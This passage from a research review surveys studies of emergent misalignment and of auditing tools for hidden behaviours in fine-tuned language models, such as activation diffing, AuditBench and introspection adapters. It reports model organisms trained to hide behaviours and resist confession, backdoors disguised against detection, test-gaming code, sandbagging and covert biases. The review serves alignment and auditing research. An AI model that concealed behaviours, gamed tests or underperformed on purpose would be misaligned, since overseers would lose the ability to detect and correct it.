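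Removing these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is the strongest evidence that emergent misalignment uses representations the model already has.

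Removing the directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so misalignment must also arise in other ways or resist that kind of intervention. The model trained without these directions also did not learn to give bad advice in the training field. The narrow behaviour may depend on the same persona, or the intervention may have blocked bad behaviour of every kind. The experiment used a single model that had already had chat training, so it does not show whether the directions date from pre-training.

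### Where the persona latents come from

To trace the latents' origins, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models. The companies have not published their training data, so the researchers used an open collection of similar material. The persona latents were most active on stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. This suggests what kind of text may have formed the latents, but the evidence is correlational. A proper test would remove such documents from pre-training and check whether the latents still form, but Vetter and colleagues could not afford to run one.

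They tested whether fine-tuning on the documents could cause emergent misalignment. They first turned the best documents into pairs of questions and answers, keeping the human-written content. Fine-tuning on these pairs produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent. When a language model instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and remained mostly coherent. New pairs based on random documents produced only 4.0%. The subject therefore matters, but so does either the answer's format or something about text written by a model.

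Vetter and colleagues knew of no case where fine-tuning on human-written data had caused emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report one. They fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, which suggests that the format matters more than whether a person or a model wrote the text. But the most upvoted answers also caused some misalignment. Part of the effect may therefore come from the ordinary weakening of safety training that harmless data can cause, rather than from the answers being bad.

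### Why training settles on the broad solution

The persona account describes what carries the misalignment, but it does not explain why training on bad medical advice makes a model harmful on other topics too. A model that was harmful only about medicine would fit the examples equally well. One reason may be that limiting the harm to medicine is an extra condition, and nothing in the data rewards the model for learning it.

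Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that the broad solution is also easier to learn. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo's team found that it did better than the narrow solution on measures of efficiency and stability. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Soligo's team also say that the broad solution reaches a lower loss and has more influence on the model's predictions for text like its pre-training data.

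Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better general alignment than the other. The differences were small and shrank as they asked more test questions. This fits the claim that narrow solutions are hard to reach, but the test is limited because all the runs used the same data and objective, and changing only the learning rate may never lead training towards a narrow solution.

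The claim about ease and the persona account support each other. If a model already has a direction for malicious speakers, strengthening it may well take a smaller change than building a new rule that applies only to medicine. The existing persona would then explain why the broad solution is easy to learn, which would in turn explain why training strengthens the persona.

### Overlapping features

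Minegishi and colleagues (2026) give a geometric explanation based on superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Suppose the directions for "confident wrong dosage" and "cruelty" are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.3. If fine-tuning adds 10 units along the dosage direction, the activation also moves 3 units along the cruelty direction, even though none of the training examples were cruel.

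Vetter and colleagues report that datasets whose SAE features lie close to toxic features are more likely to cause emergent misalignment. This could help developers choose which training examples to filter out, but it doesn't explain why the features are close together. They might be close because the same kinds of people produce both kinds of content in pre-training text, in which case the finding restates the persona account in geometric terms. Or the overlap might be an accident of fitting many concepts into limited space, in which case the explanation need not involve a persona.

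### Loss of the ability to distinguish personas

The accounts so far assume that the model's set of characters survives fine-tuning. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (presented at ICML), Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent characters. They asked models to play 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and to answer each of 30 questions about morality ten times on a scale from 0 to 5.

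After fine-tuning on insecure code, the models gave more extreme and less consistent answers. 73% of GPT-4o's answers were 0 or 5, compared with 19% before fine-tuning and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. A measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% across four models. It fell by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so most of the loss was not specific to insecure code.

Costa and Vicente also examined the activations of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B as it read 1,000 persona descriptions. They measured how many directions the differences between personas occupied, using the participation ratio

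PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. Four directions with a variance of 4 each give a PR of 4. If the variances are 13, 1, 1 and 1, the total is the same but the PR is only 1.5. In the final layer, PR was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than before, a drop about 7 points larger than after secure code. Over all 94 layers, the average difference between the two fine-tuned models was only half a point.

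This is modest evidence for collapse. Moving every persona in a malicious direction would not change the PR, so something else has happened to the representations. But the difference is small, comes from one training run per dataset, and appears in a model that both kinds of fine-tuning had badly disrupted. Its coherence score on open-ended questions fell from 99 to 46 after secure code and to 51 after insecure code. Costa and Vicente did not intervene on the representations either, so the narrowing might be a by-product of misalignment rather than a cause. They accept that collapse and a shift towards a malicious persona can occur together.

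### Harm spreads to similar prompts

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model acquires a general evil persona. They treat the effect as ordinary generalisation, in which training changes behaviour most on prompts that resemble the training data. For each of 822 test prompts, they computed

distance = 1 − cos(a, c)

where a is the original model's activation on the prompt and c is its average activation on the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had a judge score its answers for harm. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The original models' answers showed almost no such pattern.

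The correlation overstates how well the method predicts single answers, because Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. But the basic pattern appeared in many layers. This pattern also explains why misalignment is uneven, which a simple switch to an evil persona does not. Rewriting the training datasets in a different format while keeping their content reduced misalignment by about half on average.

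Li and colleagues argue against personas by comparing fine-tuned models with models that they instructed to be evil. Averaged over four models, harm from the instruction had almost no correlation with distance (−0.08), compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned models. But the correlation with the instruction varied widely between models. In Olmo 3.1 it was −0.66, close to the −0.65 with fine-tuning, whereas in Gemma 3 it was +0.69. The results count against a persona that is equally strong on every prompt, but not against one that becomes more active on prompts like those in the training data.

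Distance also predicts where behaviour will change, but not how. A model trained on wrong dosages could have generalised by making innocent mistakes on related subjects. The generalisation account needs something like a persona or a set of overlapping features to explain why the model recommends crimes instead.

### Do different datasets produce the same mechanism?

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each version, they computed the average difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far the activation at a later layer moved in the direction of this difference.

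Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five in all three models. If each model's top five had been chosen at random, we would expect them to share 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001, heads. As each model wrote its answers, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the original model's to test whether these heads affect behaviour.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
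|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

They also copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another. On average, this reproduced 59% to 119% of the heads' own effect on the probability the model assigned to a set of misaligned answers. The heads therefore function similarly in all three models, although other components must account for much of the medical misalignment.

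The study used nine test prompts, one base model and one training run for each dataset. Like other activation patches, replacing the heads does not show where fine-tuning stored the change. Nadaf found similar convergence in a larger Qwen model, where training on the same three subjects moved activations in almost the same direction (a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes).

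However, all three datasets consist of advice, and the similarity may not extend far beyond it. Li and colleagues compared the average misalignment directions of models trained on more varied data. In Olmo 3.1, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

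This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found the toxic persona latent active in every misaligned version of GPT-4o, including those trained on code. Both results could be correct, because an average difference contains everything that distinguishes the answers, including their format. In Qwen, just rewriting the medical dataset as code reduced its similarity to the original to 0.46. An SAE might separate a shared persona from these other differences. The rise to 15.3% is harder to explain, and repeating the test with a random direction would show whether it came from general disruption.

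*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, finds only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. It also attributes some apparently quick repairs from fine-tuning on good data to differences in answer length.

### Which accounts compete?

Most of the accounts answer different questions, so evidence for one is often compatible with the others.

| Account | What it explains best | What it leaves unexplained |
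|---|---|---|
| Persona and assistant latents | Which representations control the behaviour | Why training strengthens them instead of learning a narrow rule |
| Broad solution is easier | Why training does not stop at the narrow behaviour | Why the broad solution takes the form of malice |
| Overlapping features | Which datasets are risky | Whether the overlap reflects a character or is accidental |
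| Persona-model collapse | Why role-play becomes extreme and inconsistent | Whether the damage causes any harmful answers |
| Distance from training data | Which prompts draw harmful answers | Why the answers are harmful and not merely wrong |

The persona account and an accidental version of the overlap account conflict. A dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, provides a useful test because it contains nothing harmful but still causes emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues found that the dataset's misalignment direction in a Qwen model had a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the direction from bad medical advice. The persona account can explain this if odd tastes suggest a contrary or mocking character, but that explanation came after the result. Researchers could instead measure the overlap between features in new datasets, have people rate the character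 the examples suggest, and see which better predicts the harm.

Restoring an assistant latent and then testing role-play could also help distinguish collapse from a shift in persona, but nobody has reported this experiment. If the harmful answers stop but role-play stays as extreme and inconsistent as before, then collapse is real but does not cause the harm. If role-play recovers too, the model's set of characters was probably still intact.

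The persona account may conflict less with Li and colleagues' findings than it appears to. Researchers could test this by measuring how much the persona latents' activity rises on each test prompt. If it rises most on prompts close to the training data, both accounts describe the same process, which acts through the persona latents and is strongest near the training data. If it rises equally on all prompts while the harm varies, the persona latents cannot explain the pattern Li and colleagues found.

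Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have developed the competing explanations without testing them against one another. New explanations also keep appearing. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), for example, proposes that misalignment can come from training a model to contradict what it represents as true. That might explain why training on false medical advice causes misalignment, but it is not obvious how it would explain the same effect from training on a taste for bad recorder music.

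## Do internal tools find hidden behaviours that output tests miss?

Auditors often do not know which behaviour they are looking for, unlike the researchers who explained emergent misalignment. Researchers therefore compare auditing methods by giving model organisms to an investigator without saying what behaviour to look for. The investigator is usually another language model, because human auditors are scarce and cannot repeat a test once they know the answer.

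Two of the largest tests of internal tools seem to disagree. In the first, an investigator that could see how activations differed between the original and fine-tuned models did far better than one that could only ask questions. In the second, internal tools seldom helped, and better prompting gave the best results. Differences in the models, baselines and tools used explain much of the disagreement.

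### Reading the average difference

The first test introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed it to infer what a model learned without seeing the fine-tuning data:

1. Run the reference model and the updated model on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text.
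2. At the middle layer, subtract the reference model's activations from the updated model's. Average the result over all the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens.
3. Decode each average into words. One way, the logit lens, applies the model's own last step, which turns activations into token probabilities. Another, Patchscope, inserts the vector into a prompt made of repeated words, such as "cat → cat, tree → tree, ?", and records which word the model produces next.
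4. Steer the updated model with the average while it answers 20 ordinary requests, using the largest multiple that leaves the answers coherent.

For token position j, with N texts, the average is

δⱼ = (1/N) Σ (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

Averaging across the texts cancels what is specific to each one and keeps what fine-tuning has added to all of them. The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, so if the decoded words are about baking, the training probably was too.

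Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. Steering was just as revealing. The researchers asked steered models for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A model that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning produced "a cozy cat coffee", and one trained on risky financial advice produced a pitch for high-growth stocks.

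### How much the lens helped an investigator

Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one was the cat lover. OpenAI's GPT-5 acted as the investigator and could send a limited number of prompts to both the reference model and the updated one. In some runs it also received the decoded words and steered answers, and in the others it received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests. A second language model, which was given the correct answer, graded each of GPT-5's descriptions from 1 to 5.

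| Investigator | Broad objective (grade 2 or more) | Details (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| With ADL, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Without ADL, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

ADL therefore made the investigator more than twice as likely to identify the broad objective and about 30 times as likely to get the details. The second ratio is so large because investigators without ADL almost never got the details. The 1% figure presumably counts individual runs, since one model out of 33 would be 3%. The standard for identifying the broad objective was lenient. For a model with emergent misalignment, a grade of 2 required either naming the subject of the training or noticing that the advice was bad. An investigator could earn it by reporting that a model had been trained on medical topics, without realising that the model was dangerous.

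Another group, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), later repeated part of the test in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, running ADL on three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The average grade was 3.55 with ADL and no prompts, compared with 1.80 for an investigator that could send five prompts but had no access to the model's internals. The gap was widest for risky financial advice (4.20 against 1.93) and narrowest for bad medical advice (2.93 against 1.87).

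They also gave the activation differences to two tools that describe activations in sentences. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, averaged 3.18. A natural language autoencoder, which learns to describe an activation well enough for a second network to reconstruct it from the description, averaged 2.67. The autoencoder's descriptions usually began with the genre and format of the text, and the investigator often mistook these details for the main finding.

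### Why the traces are so easy to read

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. The training data contains no news stories, so training doesn't penalise the model for representing cakes when it processes one.

To test this, they removed the trace and measured the effect on the model's predictions. At each token they replaced the part of the updated model's activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part of the reference model's:

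new activation = h′ − P(h′ − h), where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

If the trace is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. Removing it worsened predictions of the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested and improved predictions of ordinary text in two. In the third, a small Gemma model, predictions of ordinary text got slightly worse, but replacing unrelated directions worsened them about as much.

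The researchers then retrained models on 40,000 documents about false facts mixed with varying amounts of ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts weakened the traces considerably. When the amounts were equal, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. In a small Llama model, the smallest addition reduced the traces to the reference model's level, but the model also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain why its traces faded. The other two models kept more of the false facts.

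ADL found little or no trace of ordinary chat-tuning, which uses varied data, and only partial traces of fine-tuning for a particular field. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained model organisms may be poor stand-ins for the models companies release. The warning also applies to other tests on such models, including Kassem and colleagues' evaluation of Delta-Crosscoder.

The traces were still useful with a poorly matched reference model. For five false facts, the investigator did about as well when the fine-tuned model was compared with the base model from before chat-tuning, even though chat-tuning had also changed the activations. An auditor who lacks the exact previous version could use an older one, at least for a fine-tune this narrow.

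### AuditBench

The second test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), used models that were harder to investigate. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in many replies. Others appeared only in particular situations. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and another favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions.

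The researchers trained each behaviour into the model in two ways, using either 40,000 synthetic documents describing how the model behaves or 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They then trained every model not to confess, using either supervised examples of evasive replies or a method called KTO, which also penalised examples of confessions. The KTO models confessed less. Fourteen behaviours and four combinations of training gave 56 models.

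The investigator was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess described the behaviour. They repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

With plain chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used only outputs, raised this to 58.0%. A helper model wrote up to 100 varied openings at a time, and the target continued them as raw text, outside the usual chat format. Of two similar tools, one made the target write the user's next message (53.2%) and the other supplied the first words of the target's reply (51.6%).

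The five internal tools were an SAE, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on the training:

| Behaviour learned from | Training against confession | Internal tools compared with plain chat | Raw text continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | 46.9% against 40.2% | 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% |
| Demonstrations | Supervised | About the same, near 34% | Modest gain |
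| Demonstrations | KTO | 3.8 points worse | At most 2.1 points better |

These averages include steering towards honesty, which did badly everywhere and succeeded in only 22.3% of runs overall. Even so, the internal tools clearly helped with only one of the four kinds of model.

The success rate of raw text continuation, 58.0% overall, also depends heavily on how the models were trained. Since the four groups are equal in size, the rate works out at about 31% on models trained from demonstrations, compared with 85% on models trained from documents. A model trained on thousands of documents about itself readily generates similar text. The best output tool therefore seems to exploit the same weakness as ADL, a strong imprint of uniform training documents, and its lead may shrink on more realistic models too.

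Internal tools found behaviours that plain chat missed, but in two cases better prompting found them at least as reliably. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. Plain chat exposed this in 1 run out of 16. An SAE pointed the investigator towards regulation and raised the number to 8, and activation oracles raised it to 14, but two of the output tools reached 15. For the model that flattered Anthropic researchers, no internal tool helped. When the investigator made the target write the user's messages, the target invented users who worked at Anthropic, which exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs out of 16.

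### Evidence that the investigator could not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator, by passing each tool's output straight to a classifier. Some tools produced good evidence in this test but did not improve the full investigation. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

Investigators often fail to use a tool they are given. One such tool lets the investigator have the target model continue raw text. When the investigator had to write the opening text itself, it never tried the tool in two thirds of runs. It found the hidden behaviours in only about 15% of runs, although the automated version of the tool reliably revealed them.

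A tool can also distract the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often produced false confessions of misalignment, which the investigator then pursued. An output tool called Petri, which supplied summaries of earlier test conversations, also distracted investigators. Those who read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as those without them, and half of these investigators used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. Overall, access to Petri lowered the success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%.

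Finally, good evidence is easier to recognise when you already know the answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE analysis identified latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a strong hint. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never checked for this kind of cheating.

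ADL's investigator had fewer chances to make these mistakes because it received the decoded words and steered answers at the start, with instructions for interpreting them, and did not have to decide whether to use the tool. It was also a stronger model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as investigators improve, so a tool's low score in AuditBench may partly reflect the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5.

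### Why the tests disagree

Differences in how the models learned their behaviour explain part of the disagreement. Twenty of the 33 models in the ADL test learned from uniform documents with no ordinary text mixed in, which leaves the clearest traces. In AuditBench, internal tools helped only on models trained on documents. Its other models were trained on equal numbers of demonstrations and ordinary conversations, and Minder and colleagues had found that an equal share of ordinary text was enough to make their investigator fail. The comparison is inexact because they mixed web text into training on false facts, whereas AuditBench mixed conversations into training on habits.

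How well ADL compares with output tests also depends on the baseline. ADL beat an investigator that wrote its own prompts. In AuditBench, that kind of baseline scored 35.5%, but adding a helper model that wrote many prompts at once raised the score by more than 20 percentage points. Nobody has compared ADL with this stronger baseline on the same models. ADL also did worse than Diff Mining, Kocher and colleagues' method of comparing output logits.

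The third difference is whether the tool could compare the model with its reference version. ADL subtracts one model from the other, but no tool in AuditBench does. The descriptions by Sheshadri and colleagues make this clear:

- The SAE was trained on the original Llama model, but the tool lists the latents active in the target without checking whether they were equally active in the original.
- The logit lens compares a middle layer with the last layer of the same model.
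- The activation oracles read the target's activations alone.
- The steering vectors come from the target's responses to contrasting prompts.
- The chat and prompting tools have access only to the target.

Most of what these tools report would therefore be true of the original model too, and the investigator has to guess which part is unusual. This may partly explain why activation oracles did well when Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave them differences between two models, but helped less consistently in AuditBench, where they received input from only one. However, the models and investigators also differed. A proper test would be to run each AuditBench tool twice, with and without the original Llama model for comparison.

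AuditBench therefore provides good evidence about auditors who have only the updated model, but little about model diffing. Developers who have just fine-tuned a model have both versions, so the relevant question for them is whether comparing the versions' internals reveals more than comparing their outputs. Neither method is better in every case.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested ways of comparing two models by their weights, activations and outputs. The tests used models with backdoors, and no method worked on all of them. On unmodified backdoors, comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method. But output and activation comparisons work only if the hidden behaviour leaves some trace on ordinary text. When the researchers trained the models to suppress that trace, both did much worse, while the best weight comparison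 was mostly unaffected. Other disguises made the weight comparisons fail. The researchers also trained placebo models on the same prompts with normal answers. Some apparent detections also appeared in the placebos, so in those cases the methods had detected the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

### Training models to describe themselves

Another approach is to ask the updated model what has changed. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes each version describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach this adapter to a new fine-tune of the same model and ask the fine-tuned model whether it does anything unusual.

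With the adapter, an investigator succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, about the same as the 58.0% with the best prompting tool. The adapter was less successful on a Llama model with 52 hidden behaviours designed to score well with reward models. With the adapter, the model's answers acknowledged 16 of these behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never mentioned that purpose.

The adapter also reports behaviours that don't exist. It claimed some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of replies from two models that did underperform deliberately, but also in 15.8% of replies from models that did not. If one model in ten underperforms on purpose, one such claim raises the probability that a given model does so from 10% to only about 19%.

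The reliability of introspection adapters varies greatly from one fine-tune to the next. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested them on seven hidden behaviours in Qwen3-14B. The share of correct reports ranged from zero to 100%. Where it was near zero, the adapter described wrong behaviours more than 95% of the time, so an auditor could not have told from how the adapter answered whether it was right. Their own method trains a separate adapter for each model from its fine-tuning data. It gave some correct reports for all seven behaviours and roughly halved the false ones, but outside auditors seldom have the fine-tuning data.

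### Describing changes that nobody intended

All these adapters were tested on behaviours that researchers had planted. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 213 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B or Gemma 3 12B that people had published online for their own purposes. Each fine-tune and its reference model received 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware. A language model scored each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully compliant). The difference between the two models' average scores in a category showed whether the fine-tune had become safer, riskier or neither in that category.

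They then trained adapters to report these changes. In a LoRA fine-tune, a layer's output is Wx + UVx, where Wx comes from the reference model and UVx from the fine-tuning. An ordinary adapter receives only the input x, but the new design, DAIA, receives Wx and UVx separately, so it can separate what fine-tuning added from what was already there. In one test on Qwen, giving DAIA their sum instead cut its macro-F1, a score that counts each possible answer equally, from 32.5 to 17.5. This is further evidence that access to the reference model helps.

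The table shows how often DAIA correctly answered "safer", "riskier" or "unchanged". For comparison, it includes the results of a probe trained on the model's activations and of always giving the most common answer in the training data.

| Tested on | Model | DAIA | Probe | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fine-tunes, familiar categories | Qwen | 72.6% | 66.4% | 64.6% |
| | Gemma | 60.6% | 50.9% | 53.7% |
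| Familiar fine-tunes, new categories | Qwen | 66.9% | 64.8% | 43.7% |
| | Gemma | 61.2% | 64.7% | 45.0% |
| New fine-tunes, new categories | Qwen | 56.3% | 45.0% | 48.4% |
| | Gemma | 51.9% | 47.1% | 51.0% |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing in every setting. DAIA did better, but when both the fine-tune and the category were new, it beat always giving the most common answer by only 8 points on Qwen and 1 point on Gemma. In that test, its macro-F1 on Gemma was 26.3, below the 31.3 for random guessing. The tests on new fine-tunes used only about a tenth of the 213 models.

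Some of the labels may be unreliable too, so some of DAIA's errors may be errors in the labels. The researchers counted a change of 0.08 points in the average as a shift. The political persuasion category has 20 requests, so one reply scoring two points higher raises the average by 0.1, enough to change the label from "unchanged" to "riskier".

Unlike a probe, DAIA can also write a report of 200 to 300 words. A language model compared these reports with reference reports based on the two models' actual replies, and rated them higher than reports from an ordinary adapter or from the fine-tune alone. But every question named a category, as in "How did your safety behavior change for fraud and social engineering?", so the method cannot yet find a kind of change that nobody thought to ask about. It was also trained on the results of output tests, so the experiment shows that it can partly predict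 those results, but not that it can detect what they miss. Developers could use it to decide which fine-tunes to test first.

### Whether to believe a self-report

A model can report its own behaviour correctly without self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. The predictions were no better than the same models' predictions about capable AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Asking in the first person also made models understate their harmful behaviour. Training can make self-reports more accurate, but *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) cautions that this is not direct evidence that a model has access to the causes of its outputs.

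A model that describes the typical effects of fine-tuning will often be right about a typical fine-tune but wrong about an unusual one, which is the kind auditors most need to catch. Auditors can guard against this by attaching the same adapter to the reference model and a placebo fine-tune, then discounting any description that all three models produce.

Internal tools might also help check the reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) fine-tuned models on a task that gave them preferences, then asked the models what they preferred. In models that answered accurately, the components that mattered for making a choice were more like those that mattered for describing it than in models that didn't. The experiment covered one restricted setting, and nobody has tried the check on reports from introspection adapters.

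## Can internal measurements predict a behaviour change before it shows?

Auditing tools and self-reports describe a change after training has produced it, but developers would rather know in advance. Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that only people who understand a model's mechanisms can anticipate its next change. Researchers have tried three kinds of prediction, and each is useful only if it outperforms a simpler method.

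| Prediction | When researchers make it | What it has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the data | Before fine-tuning | Assuming no change, or running a short trial fine-tune and testing it |
| Early warning | During fine-tuning | Output tests on the same intermediate versions |
| Forecast of a later update | After fine-tuning, before the next one | Output tests of the current model, combined with what is known about its training and the next dataset |

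*A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) compares sources of information fairly by keeping the predictor and its training procedure the same and varying only the input. The input is either facts available before fine-tuning (such as dataset statistics), signals from early training (such as loss curves), or both. Researchers could test whether activations help by adding them as another input and checking whether the prediction error falls. Most tests of predictions from internal measurements have used weaker comparisons.

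### Forecasting from the data

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to forecast the effect of a dataset without training on it. They run the untrained model (here, the model before fine-tuning) on each of the n training examples and record its activation hᵢ at the last token. They then average these activations at each layer:

s = (1/n) Σ hᵢ

Next, they give the model test prompts and add a multiple of this average to its activations at every layer:

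new activation = a + α × s

The model's answers under this steering serve as the forecast of how it will behave after fine-tuning. The idea is that the average contains faint statistical traces of whatever the data will teach, and adding it to the activations amplifies them.

The researchers tested this on datasets designed to make a model prefer pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. People and language models had removed every example visibly connected to the target. The researchers then asked Qwen3-14B questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and counted the answers that named the target.

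| Target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but missed most of the rise, and the forecast for New York had the wrong direction. The average error was 40.5 percentage points, only slightly better than the 46.0 points from assuming that fine-tuning would change nothing.

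A control experiment partly explains the New York result. Fine-tuning on a dataset without the planted preference also cut the model's preference for New York, to 0.8%, which is slightly lower than with the planted data. The drop therefore came from fine-tuning itself. The method may have detected the planted data's small pull towards New York but missed the much larger effect of fine-tuning on any data of this kind.

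The scaling factor α is a more serious problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values between 0 and 8 and reported the best result as the prediction. A real forecaster would have to fix α, or a rule for choosing it, before seeing any outcome. The New York figure suggests that "best" meant the highest rate. If so, the method could never forecast a fall, because α = 0 gives the untrained model's own rate. The forecast also depends heavily on α. For Reagan, it came nowhere near 98.4% with α at 1, 2 or 3. It was 15–19% with α at 1 and 18–21% with α at 2, depending on how many training examples were averaged. With α at 3 it was between 0% and 12%, because steering that strongly made the model write nonsense.

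The published baselines were easy to beat. A keyword search and a language model that read the data both predicted a rate of 0% for every target, but the researchers had already cleaned the datasets with the same kinds of filter. Adding a random vector gave rates below 2%.

The method did no better on safety. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe replies to 40.75% of attack prompts. The researchers forecast the rate after training on each of four datasets, two of harmless instructions and two of computer code. The average error was 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for assuming no change. They forecast the highest rate, 52.1%, for one of the instruction datasets, but its actual rate was 44.9%. The secure code dataset produced the highest actual rate, 47.9%.

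A forecast took about 450 seconds of computing time on Qwen3-14B, while fine-tuning took between 1,700 and 2,500. Forecasting saved more time on a Gemma model. But a developer could use the same 450 seconds to fine-tune on part of the data and test the result. That test would also capture the general effects of fine-tuning that the forecast missed for New York. Wang, Xu and colleagues did not report a comparison between the forecast and this alternative. They acknowledge that the task would be harder if the biased examples were mixed with ordinary ones, as they usually would be in practice.

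### Predicting where a change will spread

A more modest aim is to predict which questions a harmful fine-tune will affect most. In their June 2026 study of emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues tried to do this with activations from before the fine-tuning. For each test question, they took the model's activation a on the prompt and computed

xⱼ = (a·dⱼ)²

for 150 randomly chosen activations dⱼ. They then used Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, to predict each question's alignment score after fine-tuning. They applied it to 320 questions about harmful subjects and 1,414 ordinary user questions.

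In cross-validation, which tests a regression on data not used to fit it, the predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores (R² of 0.2 to 0.5). Permutation tests, which repeat the analysis with shuffled scores, showed that this result was very unlikely to be due to chance. The errors were still large, typically 71–89% of the error from predicting the average score for every question (√(1 − R²)). If scores varied by about 10 points from question to question, the predictions would typically be off by 7 to 9 points.

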